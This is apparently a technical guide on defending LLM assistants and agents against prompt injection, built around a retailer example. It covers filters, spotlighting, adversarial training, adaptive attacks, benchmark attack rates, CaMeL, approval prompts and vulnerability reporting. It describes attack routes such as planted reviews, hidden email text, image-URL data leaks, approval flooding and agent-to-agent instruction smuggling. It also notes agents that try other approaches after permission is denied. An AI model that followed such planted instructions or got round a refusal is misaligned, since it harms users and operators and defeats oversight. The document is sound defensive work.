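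Classifiers miss attacks that don't resemble their training examples. They also flag legitimate messages, and because attacks are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose the retailer's assistant gets a million messages over ten months, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

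| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

If the filter blocks every message it flags, it will block ten honest messages for every attack. If staff instead spend two minutes checking each flagged message, the reviews will take 366 hours. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 attacks, only about 9% of flagged messages would still be attacks. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about half.

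The 99% is also likely to be optimistic, because people who build filters usually measure them on attacks they already know about.

False alarms do a different kind of damage when the filter flags a document that an agent needs. PromptGuard, a widely used detector, discards any email or document it flags. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which PromptGuard blocked most of the injections against an agent, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' real tasks. At the retailer, a competitor could stop the assistant answering questions about a lamp by planting a sentence in the lamp's product sheet that triggers the filter and makes the whole sheet unavailable.

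### Marking untrusted text

Text that gets past the filter goes into the context window, where the code can mark it as coming from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe Microsoft's method. The code alters the outside text in some recognisable way, and the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow any instructions in text that has it. Nothing gets blocked at this stage. The researchers tried three kinds of alteration:

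- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words, so that a review might begin `The^lamp^arrived^cracked`.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another format, such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without protection, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instruction roughly 50% to 60% of the time when asked for a summary. A plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiting halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at its ordinary tasks, so they recommend it only for stronger models such as GPT-4, which handled encoded text well.

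Delimiting fails if an attacker learns which symbols the operator uses, as Hines and colleagues acknowledge. Datamarking has a less obvious weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's phrases, which made the model less likely to recognise them as instructions. If that is mainly why it works, its success depends on how the attack is written, and the paper expects it to work poorly in some languages. This also suggests that a test with 1,000 variations on one simple attack will overstate how well the method works.

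Marking takes little effort, and David C includes it among the techniques that make injection harder. But like other labels that show where text came from, it does little against attacks in a customer's own messages.

### Training against an automated attacker

The model then processes everything in the context window, and its training on the instruction hierarchy affects which instructions it follows. This happens during ordinary text generation, so there is no separate decision that the retailer could log or adjust.

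Newer training also uses an automated attacker. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, and rewarded it for finding successful attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against GPT-Red to teach it to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks.

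This kind of training can fail if the attacker keeps finding the same weakness. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 test tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy.

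Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team had picked ones that simple attacks could already break. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. The team thinks the attack tools reuse a trick once it works, so thousands of training examples may be rewordings of a few attacks.

The PIPETTE system rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

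Training can also make a model too cautious. An agent that stops work whenever it encounters something odd will resist most injections, but it won't be much use. PIPETTE seems to have avoided this, since Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks when not under attack, up from 62% before retraining.

### Checking replies and actions

An output classifier checks the model's draft reply or tool request, often along with the conversation that led to it, and decides whether the application should release it, block it or refer it to a person. Unlike an input filter, it can check what an attack produced. An attacker may disguise a request for a dangerous recipe well, but the recipe itself usually has to be readable to be useful.

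Output checks work less well when the harm isn't visible in the text. A refund looks the same whether the lamp is broken or intact. A simple filter can also miss a leaked system prompt if the model has translated it, as Jawad and Brunel's tests showed. And if the application displays a reply word by word, the customer may have read part of it before the classifier finishes checking it.

Anthropic's safeguards for browser agents show how much external checks can help. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning switched on, 31.5% of injection attempts succeeded without the safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, according to figures VentureBeat reports from the model's May 2026 system card. The figures cover the safeguards as a whole, so output checking may account for only part of the reduction.

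These defences also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it works on its classifiers' false positives. This will block some security professionals doing legitimate work. The number of blocks also depends on what the rules prohibit. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5, partly because they now allow people to analyse source code. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean the classifiers have become more accurate.

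Checks also cost money because each one runs another model. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for signs that the model is misbehaving, and says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". The retailer's bill would depend on the size of the checking model. At $10 per million tokens, a million ordinary questions of 3,000 tokens each cost $30,000. Checking the same text with a classifier at a tenth of the price would add $3,000, while checking it with the main model would roughly double the bill.

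Operators often combine several defences. Microsoft uses hardened system prompts, spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Combining defences helps most when they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but close to 10% if both miss mostly the same attacks. False alarms also add up. Four checks that each wrongly block a different 1% of honest messages will together block 4%.

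### One hundred attempts at 1%

An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), as calculated earlier for the retailer's document store. This assumes that the outcome of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next, which is rarely true of real attacks.

One reason is that the 1% may be an average of very different cases. Suppose one situation in ten has a weakness that attacks exploit 10% of the time, and the other nine have none. The average success rate is still 1%. But after 100 attempts on each situation, an attacker will almost certainly have broken only the weak one, so the share of situations broken is about 10%, not 63%.

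Something like this seems to happen in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which can be compared with what independence would predict from the first figure:

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

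(The last figure is also 63% by coincidence.) The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because the cases still unbroken after many attempts are the harder ones.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal and has better odds on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Repeating the same failed message may add very little to the chance of success. The operator can also lower the odds by suspending an account after a few suspicious messages. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether they could learn between them.

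### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attackers that repeatedly proposed an attack, received a score and revised the attack. It also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

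The 12 defences were of four kinds. Three are described above: wording and marking in the prompt, training against known attacks, and filters. The fourth uses secret knowledge. For example, the application asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading a document, and treats the document as suspicious if the model fails to repeat it.

| Kind of defence | Against fixed or weaker attacks | Against adaptive attacks |
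|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and marking (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tested for StruQ |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Near zero for most defences in the study | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
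| Secret knowledge (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Almost no missed attacks claimed for Data Sentinel | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The tests used different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. Data Sentinel caught nearly every attack in Zhang, Huang and Gu's test sets but failed every time against an attacker that had adapted to it. This weakens the evidence for their four-ring design, because results on those sets are a poor guide to how either defence would handle a determined attacker.

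Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers advantages that a customer of the retailer wouldn't have, including a lot of computing power and access to the filters' confidence scores. They were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, so the study's exact percentages may not carry over to a live chatbot. But the human participants often had limited information, and on a selected set of cases they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Operators could clearly learn very little about skilled attackers from the original claims of near-zero attack success.

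The study implies that a fixed list of old attacks can show that a defence is bad, but a good score on it isn't evidence that the defence is strong. Testers need to know how the defence works, have a serious budget and include people as well as programs. They should also check the results by hand, because the models that grade attacks can make mistakes or be fooled. Even then, failing to break a defence doesn't prove that others can't.

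### Attack success rates in 2026

Many published comparisons now use Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection. It places malicious instructions in content that an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer, and measures how often the agent carries out a harmful action. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published in July. OpenAI's card gives results for Astra, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports those Gray Swan released in December. All figures below are for at least one success within 15 attempts.

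| Published by | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, July | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| Anthropic, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan, December | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

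GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different scores, so figures from different releases should not be compared directly. OpenAI's test used 1,810 selected attacks from early 2026, which seem to have been harder than the set behind Anthropic's figures. The scores therefore do not show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

OpenAI's internal tests give much lower attack success rates, because they count single attempts and use GPT-Red's attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol, and 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. However, OpenAI had trained Astra against the same family of attackers.

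The choice of test can reverse a ranking, so an operator who looks only at the developer's figures might pick the wrong model. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, indirect attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against its sibling model Luna (2.94%). On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. The tests did not include the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its own products. Anthropic also acknowledges that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, and that it refused malicious user requests less often than the other models tested. Resisting injection and refusing harmful requests are separate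 abilities, so a new model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Most of the remaining weakness in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, is in the same area, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Anthropic's larger models on the Gray Swan benchmark, which matters to the retailer because customer-service bots often run on cheaper models.

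The best results are for browser agents with the developer's own protections. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Those scenarios weren't a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, and attackers will look for whatever the test left out. Even in a random sample of that size, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

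Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but it isn't a complete outsider. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations and controls what it reports from them, but it also runs private evaluations for AI developers. It built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The partnership doesn't appear to have led to a favourable score for prompt injection, where Nvidia's model came last.

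### What a higher cost buys

Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that lowering the odds of a successful attack is worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks, though only as a limited part of a defence. Schneier believes that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but says that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". David C advises making attacks harder and being wary of any product that claims to "stop" them.

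The argument works best when the attacker wants something of limited value. Suppose each attempt to trick the retailer's assistant into a $40 refund costs a fraudster $1 in time and new accounts. If the success rate is *p*, the average profit per attempt is

$$40p - 1$$

dollars. At a success rate of 5%, the fraudster makes $1 per attempt. At 1%, they lose 60 cents, and a sensible fraudster gives up. The break-even point is 2.5%, so a defence that is far from perfect can still end this kind of fraud. Repeated attempts also leave traces. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, and an operator who notices failed tool calls may catch them before they succeed.

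An attacker can avoid some of these difficulties by renting the same model and practising in private. They can also reuse what works. The wording that SECRET found for one model extracted documents from others. A single planted review can reach many people. If 1,000 customers ask about a lamp and the instruction in its review works 0.2% of the time, it will affect two of them on average.

The fraudster's calculation is also very different when a single success is valuable. If a finance director's mailbox is worth $1 million to a thief and each attempt costs $1, the thief profits on average at any success rate above one in a million. OpenAI's best figure for Astra is a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and that covers only direct attacks.

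## Designs that limit the damage

If operators can't make the model fail rarely enough, they can assume it will sometimes follow instructions it shouldn't, and work out what protections the surrounding code still guarantees. David C suggests starting from the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

Suppose the model supplies the order number, amount and card number to the retailer's refund tool. An attacker with direct access could send $99 to their own card as often as they liked. A safer tool takes only an order number and an item. Its code looks up the price and the card used to pay, then checks that the order belongs to the logged-in account and that the item hasn't already been refunded. A misled model can then at most refund something the customer bought.

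Security engineers use the term least privilege for giving a program only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that organises files in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The standard search command `find` can also run code on the files it finds, so they suggest giving the assistant a tool that can only search.

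### Privileges that depend on whose text the model reads

David C also passes on a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If the window holds text from several parties, the cautious reading is that the model keeps only the privileges they all share:

$$P_{\text{model}} = P_{\text{customer}} \cap P_{\text{supplier}} \cap P_{\text{reviewer}}$$

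Customers may look up their own orders and request refunds on them, but reviewers may not do either on someone else's account. The search for the cracked lamp returned two reviews and a supplier's product sheet, so under this rule the refund tool would switch off and the customer couldn't get her $40 back through the assistant.

The retailer can avoid this by splitting the work between two model runs. The first receives the customer's messages, her order and the returns policy, and can request a refund. The second has no tools and answers product questions from the reviews and product sheets. Its answers go to the customer's screen but not into the first run's context window, because a summary of a review is still partly the reviewer's text. One drawback is that the run handling refunds has no access to the nine reviews that report the same crack.

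The rule also limits what the customer's own messages can do. Customers may request refunds but not approve them, so the model should only be able to file a claim, which ordinary code then approves or rejects. If the code pays claims automatically up to a total of $100 per account per month, false claims about the base on Monday and the shade on Thursday count toward the same limit. A dishonest customer can still steal up to $100 a month per account, but the retailer sets that maximum in advance.

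### One request through CaMeL

Some tasks require both reading outside text and using a powerful tool. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting these tasks between a privileged model, which has the tools but never reads outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text without access to tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, shows that an attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning a false value, such as the wrong email address, which the privileged model then uses. CaMeL, the system described in that paper, keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from.

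Suppose a buyer at the retailer asks an AI office assistant to send the September returns report to the contact named in the last email from Brightline, a lamp supplier. That email includes a forwarded message from an outsider, who used hidden text to claim that the contact's address has changed and to tell the assistant to attach the customer list too.

1. The privileged model reads the buyer's request and the tool descriptions, and nothing else. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python:

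```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Brightline")
address = quarantined_model("Find the contact's address",
                            email, EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("September returns")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It stores the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it. The privileged model never sees the contents.
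3. The quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, so it can't attach the customer list, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. The hidden text misleads it into returning the outsider's address.
4. The interpreter stores that address. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's untrusted label.
5. The interpreter fetches the report, whose label lists the retailer's staff and Brightline's contacts as permitted readers.
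6. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that receive the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Here the policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. The outsider isn't one, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the buyer about it.

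If the email had been honest, the address would have been on the list and the report would have gone out without a question.

The plan works much like a parameterised query. The program's structure is fixed before any outside text arrives, so the email can fill in a value but can't add a command. Unlike a false order number in a query, a false value can do harm here, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy. If the plan contains an "if", outside text can also affect which planned branch runs.

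### Security gained and tasks lost

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, Slack, banking and travel accounts, with attackers' instructions planted in some of the data. The CaMeL paper claimed, in the version Willison quoted in April 2025 in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other teams support this claim on security but much less on usefulness.

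*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the paper's set-up. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports no successful attacks on CaMeL with GPT-4o mini, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended model.

Both papers promote a competing defence, so their teams had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format, because its privileged model has to write code to handle the output before seeing any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't give this format. They added it, as the original CaMeL team had done.

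Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested five models in systems where a lead agent hands jobs to specialised ones. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the attacks were too weak to show how much CaMeL protects the best models.

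Most of the lost tasks failed because the plan was fixed too early. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can try something else, but CaMeL can take only the branches that the privileged model anticipated. In some failures, an agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the lead agent's program continued anyway. With a similar failure at the retailer, the buyer might unknowingly send Brightline the August report.

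In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, each with at least one useful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 37.8% of cases. With CaMeL, both figures were zero for GPT-4o and the three other models in the main comparison.

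A zero attack rate means little if the agent completes no tasks. But these are tasks that CaMeL can't plan for, and the result doesn't show how often a business would face them. The retailer's refunds mostly follow the same few steps, while the steps for tracing and resolving a missing delivery depend on what the agent finds along the way.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer's screen. The privileged model has to prepare for many things that might appear on the screen, so its plans average 41.1 tool calls and nearly 40 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and fewer than 4 branches on AgentDojo.

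### When one protected agent instructs another

The 0.2% of attacks that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test all exploited the same gap. In one demonstration, a user asks a lead agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applicants from a database where an attacker has planted an instruction. The lead agent puts the request and the summary in a single message to a third agent, which handles notifications. That agent treats messages from the lead agent as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the attacker's instruction as trusted text and adds a line to its plan that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

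Every agent was running CaMeL correctly. The failure came from joining a trusted instruction and untrusted data into one string, the same mistake that makes SQL injection possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a repair similar to the one for SQL injection. They separated instructions from data in each message between agents and had the interpreter reject any instruction that depended on a tool's output. No attack then succeeded, but completion of the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

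### Policies that people have to write

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their results measure only how well it protects the choice of actions. In the Brightline example, that version would have sent the report to the outsider.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Adding ordinary policies reduced this only to 23.1%. A strict mode reduced it to zero by also tracking indirect influence, as in this plan:

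```
queue = "normal"
if quarantined_model("Does this email mention a fire?", email):
    queue = "urgent"
```

If the email doesn't mention a fire, the last line doesn't run. The value "normal" came from the plan, so simple tracking labels it as trusted, although it depends on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies such gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Strict tracking closes them but labels more values as untrusted, so it will presumably block more legitimate actions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* adds that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings.

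Each CaMeL policy also looks at one tool call at a time. The retailer might require that every return the assistant opens gets closed, which is a rule about the whole plan. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a diagram of every state it could pass through, and a program checks the rule on every path before any tool runs:

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{opened} \Rightarrow \text{Eventually}(\text{closed})\big)$$

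If the check fails, the privileged model gets a description of the path that broke the rule and can write a new plan. The check wouldn't catch the customer who claims a refund for the base on Monday and the shade on Thursday, because each claim has a separate plan, so the refund code still has to keep its own running total.

A few rules can prevent many attacks in a known environment. *LivePI* (2026) reports that adding seven custom rules to a policy gate for the agent OpenClaw reduced attack success to zero in its tests. The defence rarely interfered with ordinary tasks, but this part of the test was fairly easy because the custom rules didn't cover many of the tools those tasks used. The operator also has to keep the rules up to date. If Brightline's contact leaves to join a rival and nobody edits the list, the policy will still allow the report to be sent to her.

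Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on adding more AI. But he worries about any design that makes end users think about security policies, which he finds hard himself even after two decades in application security.

### Six patterns for narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building assistants for particular jobs, so that untrusted text can't trigger any harmful action, and describe six patterns for doing this.

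| Pattern | What it forbids | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions | Tool results going back to the model | Choice of action, against text planted in the results | Refuses requests nobody foresaw; the model can't discuss results |
| Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls first | Outside text changing the list | Choice of action, but not the content of an email or other argument | The assistant can't react to surprises |
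| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | One document influencing how the assistant treats another | All the other documents | Works only for jobs that split up neatly |
| Dual LLM: one model has tools, another reads outside text | The model with tools reading that text | Choice of action, though extracted values may be false | The planner can't adapt to what the text contains |
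| Code-then-execute: the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Outside text changing the program | Choice of action, plus data flows if the system adds labels and policies | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context-minimisation: the code deletes the user's message after turning it into a request | The user's wording influencing the final reply | The reply, against many direct injections | The reply ignores anything left out of the request |

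The first five patterns mainly guard against text from third parties, although an action-selector also limits a dishonest user to the actions on its list. CaMeL treats the user's request as fully trusted. If a dishonest customer types the request, the privileged model will plan what the customer asks for, and only the checks inside the tools can block it.

One of the paper's case studies is a furniture retailer's support chatbot. The proposed design keeps customer reviews out of the chatbot's document search, which removes the easiest place to plant malicious text, and treats the customer's own message as the main risk. A classifier could reject off-topic questions, but a user can get around it by asking about sofas and something unrelated in the same message. A stricter version accepts only messages that closely resemble a request on an approved list.

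Their third option, context-minimisation, would help the lamp retailer with Ben, who spent twenty minutes coaxing the assistant into promising a 90-day refund. The first model run reduces his latest message to a few fixed fields, such as the topic "returns" and the product "lamp". The code then fetches the policy, and a fresh run writes the reply from only the fields and the policy, without Ben's coaxing. But a customer who writes that the lamp burned his hand gets the same reply about returns unless the developer included a field for injuries.

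### Harm that needs no forbidden action

These designs control which tools run and where data goes, so they do little about harm from the reply itself. Anna got her false refund promise by asking an honest question, and the fresh run could still misread the policy and tell her the same thing. A permitted reply can also contain an insult. The rival can still find the bulk discount in ten questions, because every reply along the way is permitted.

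A reply can also leak data if the designer doesn't treat displaying it as an action. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, needed no email tool. If CaMeL had handled the employee's question, it might have searched the mailbox, had the quarantined model summarise the results, and shown the summary. The attacker's email could still have put an image address carrying private data into that summary. Preventing this requires either a policy on what the assistant may display or display code that doesn't load outside images. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* extends CaMeL's policies to cover unsafe data in the user's final answer.

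### Asking a person to approve

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system can ask a person to approve it. The buyer would probably notice if the returns report was about to go to an unknown address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a vigilant user could prevent many attacks on an email assistant by checking emails before they are sent. They add that an email is fairly easy to check on a desktop screen but much harder to check when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

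Some attacks aren't visible to the person approving an agent's actions. An email can carry stolen data in invisible characters. A coding agent that can't install a malicious package without permission can include the package in its code, and the programmer may then install it. A permission prompt may also show a command without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

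That paper also has evidence of people approving agents' actions without checking them. Of the 290 reports it analysed, 105 involved problems with users' review of agents' actions. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts gave too little information for an informed decision (some reports fall into both groups). The reports all come from cases where something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often people usually approve by habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust in the agent.

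Attackers can try to exploit this by triggering many approval requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding a simulated approver with requests always succeeded when their number was unlimited. With limits, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time for most of the designs tested. The researchers chose how error-prone the approver was, so the simulation can't establish how real staff would behave. It does illustrate why the number of requests matters, since each one is another chance for a mistake.

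The retailer can do a similar calculation with staff time. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 conversations a day and makes three tool calls in each. Approving every call at ten seconds each would take staff over eight hours a day, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read the request. If they review only the 20 refunds above $100, they can spend two minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. This is safe only if the calls that skip review can't do much harm. *Approve What, Exactly?* warns that approval protects only the effects the reviewer is asked about, and that an agent's own account of where a request came from isn't a good reason to skip approval.

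Coding tools already reduce the number of approval prompts in several ways. Anthropic says it cut these prompts by 84% in Claude Code by running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage they can do, and approving them automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports this figure and adds that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot take the same approach, and that it works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Other products ask users to approve a whole plan, or let them write reusable permission rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a permission granted in advance may not suit a later situation.

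For a $140 refund, the retailer's prompt should show the staff member the order, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the customer's photographs of the damage. Code should take these from the database, because a misled model might misrepresent the claim. Without photographs or other evidence, the staff member can't tell any better than the model whether the lamps arrived broken.

A refusal also has to hold when the agent tries another approach. Agents often do this when someone denies them permission, and one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* couldn't tell whether the agent's next approach stayed within the limit they had tried to set. If a staff member rejects a $140 refund for two lamps, the code has to apply that refusal to the whole claim, so that the assistant can't then refund one lamp for $70 without asking.

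## Reporting, fixing and counting these flaws

Suppose two researchers report flaws to a retailer. One has found that the order-tracking page inserts typed text directly into its SQL query. The other posted a product review that made the retailer's assistant leak a customer's order details through an image URL. Security teams have an established procedure for handling SQL injection, but it works poorly for the planted review at almost every stage.

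### The order-tracking page

Suppose the order-tracking page is part of shop software that a vendor sells to many retailers. The researcher's finding then goes through these stages:

1. The vendor's engineer reproduces it, by typing the researcher's text into a test shop. Every customer's address appears, and the same thing happens on each attempt.
2. The vendor, or another authorised body, gives the flaw a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The entry lists the affected versions, so retailers can tell whether they run one.
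3. Somebody scores its severity.
4. The engineer patches the code with a parameterised query, and the vendor releases a new version.
5. The engineer adds a regression test, which tries the same text after every later change to the code and fails if other customers' orders come back.
6. The vendor closes the case, and each retailer is safe from this flaw once it installs the new version.

The score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, the score is

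$$6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \cdot AV \cdot AC \cdot PR \cdot UI$$

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four factors cover how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do anything. The order page leaks a lot of data (*C* = 0.56) to anyone with an ordinary login, and scores 6.5.

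AI products have flaws of this kind too. Version 3.0.5 of Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications, ran the contents of one settings field as code. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59528, with a severity score of 10, and version 3.0.6 fixed it. In April 2026, months after the fix came out, the security company VulnCheck reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw. A patch only protects those who install it, but anyone running Flowise can at least check the version number to see whether they have the fix.

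### The planted review

The retailer's engineer copies the review into a test shop, asks about the lamp and gets a normal answer. That proves little, because the model's output varies between runs and the search may not return the review. If the attack works in 10% of conversations, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and the engineer might reject a valid finding. To prevent this, the researcher should send the full context window, the model's version and settings, and the number of successes and attempts.

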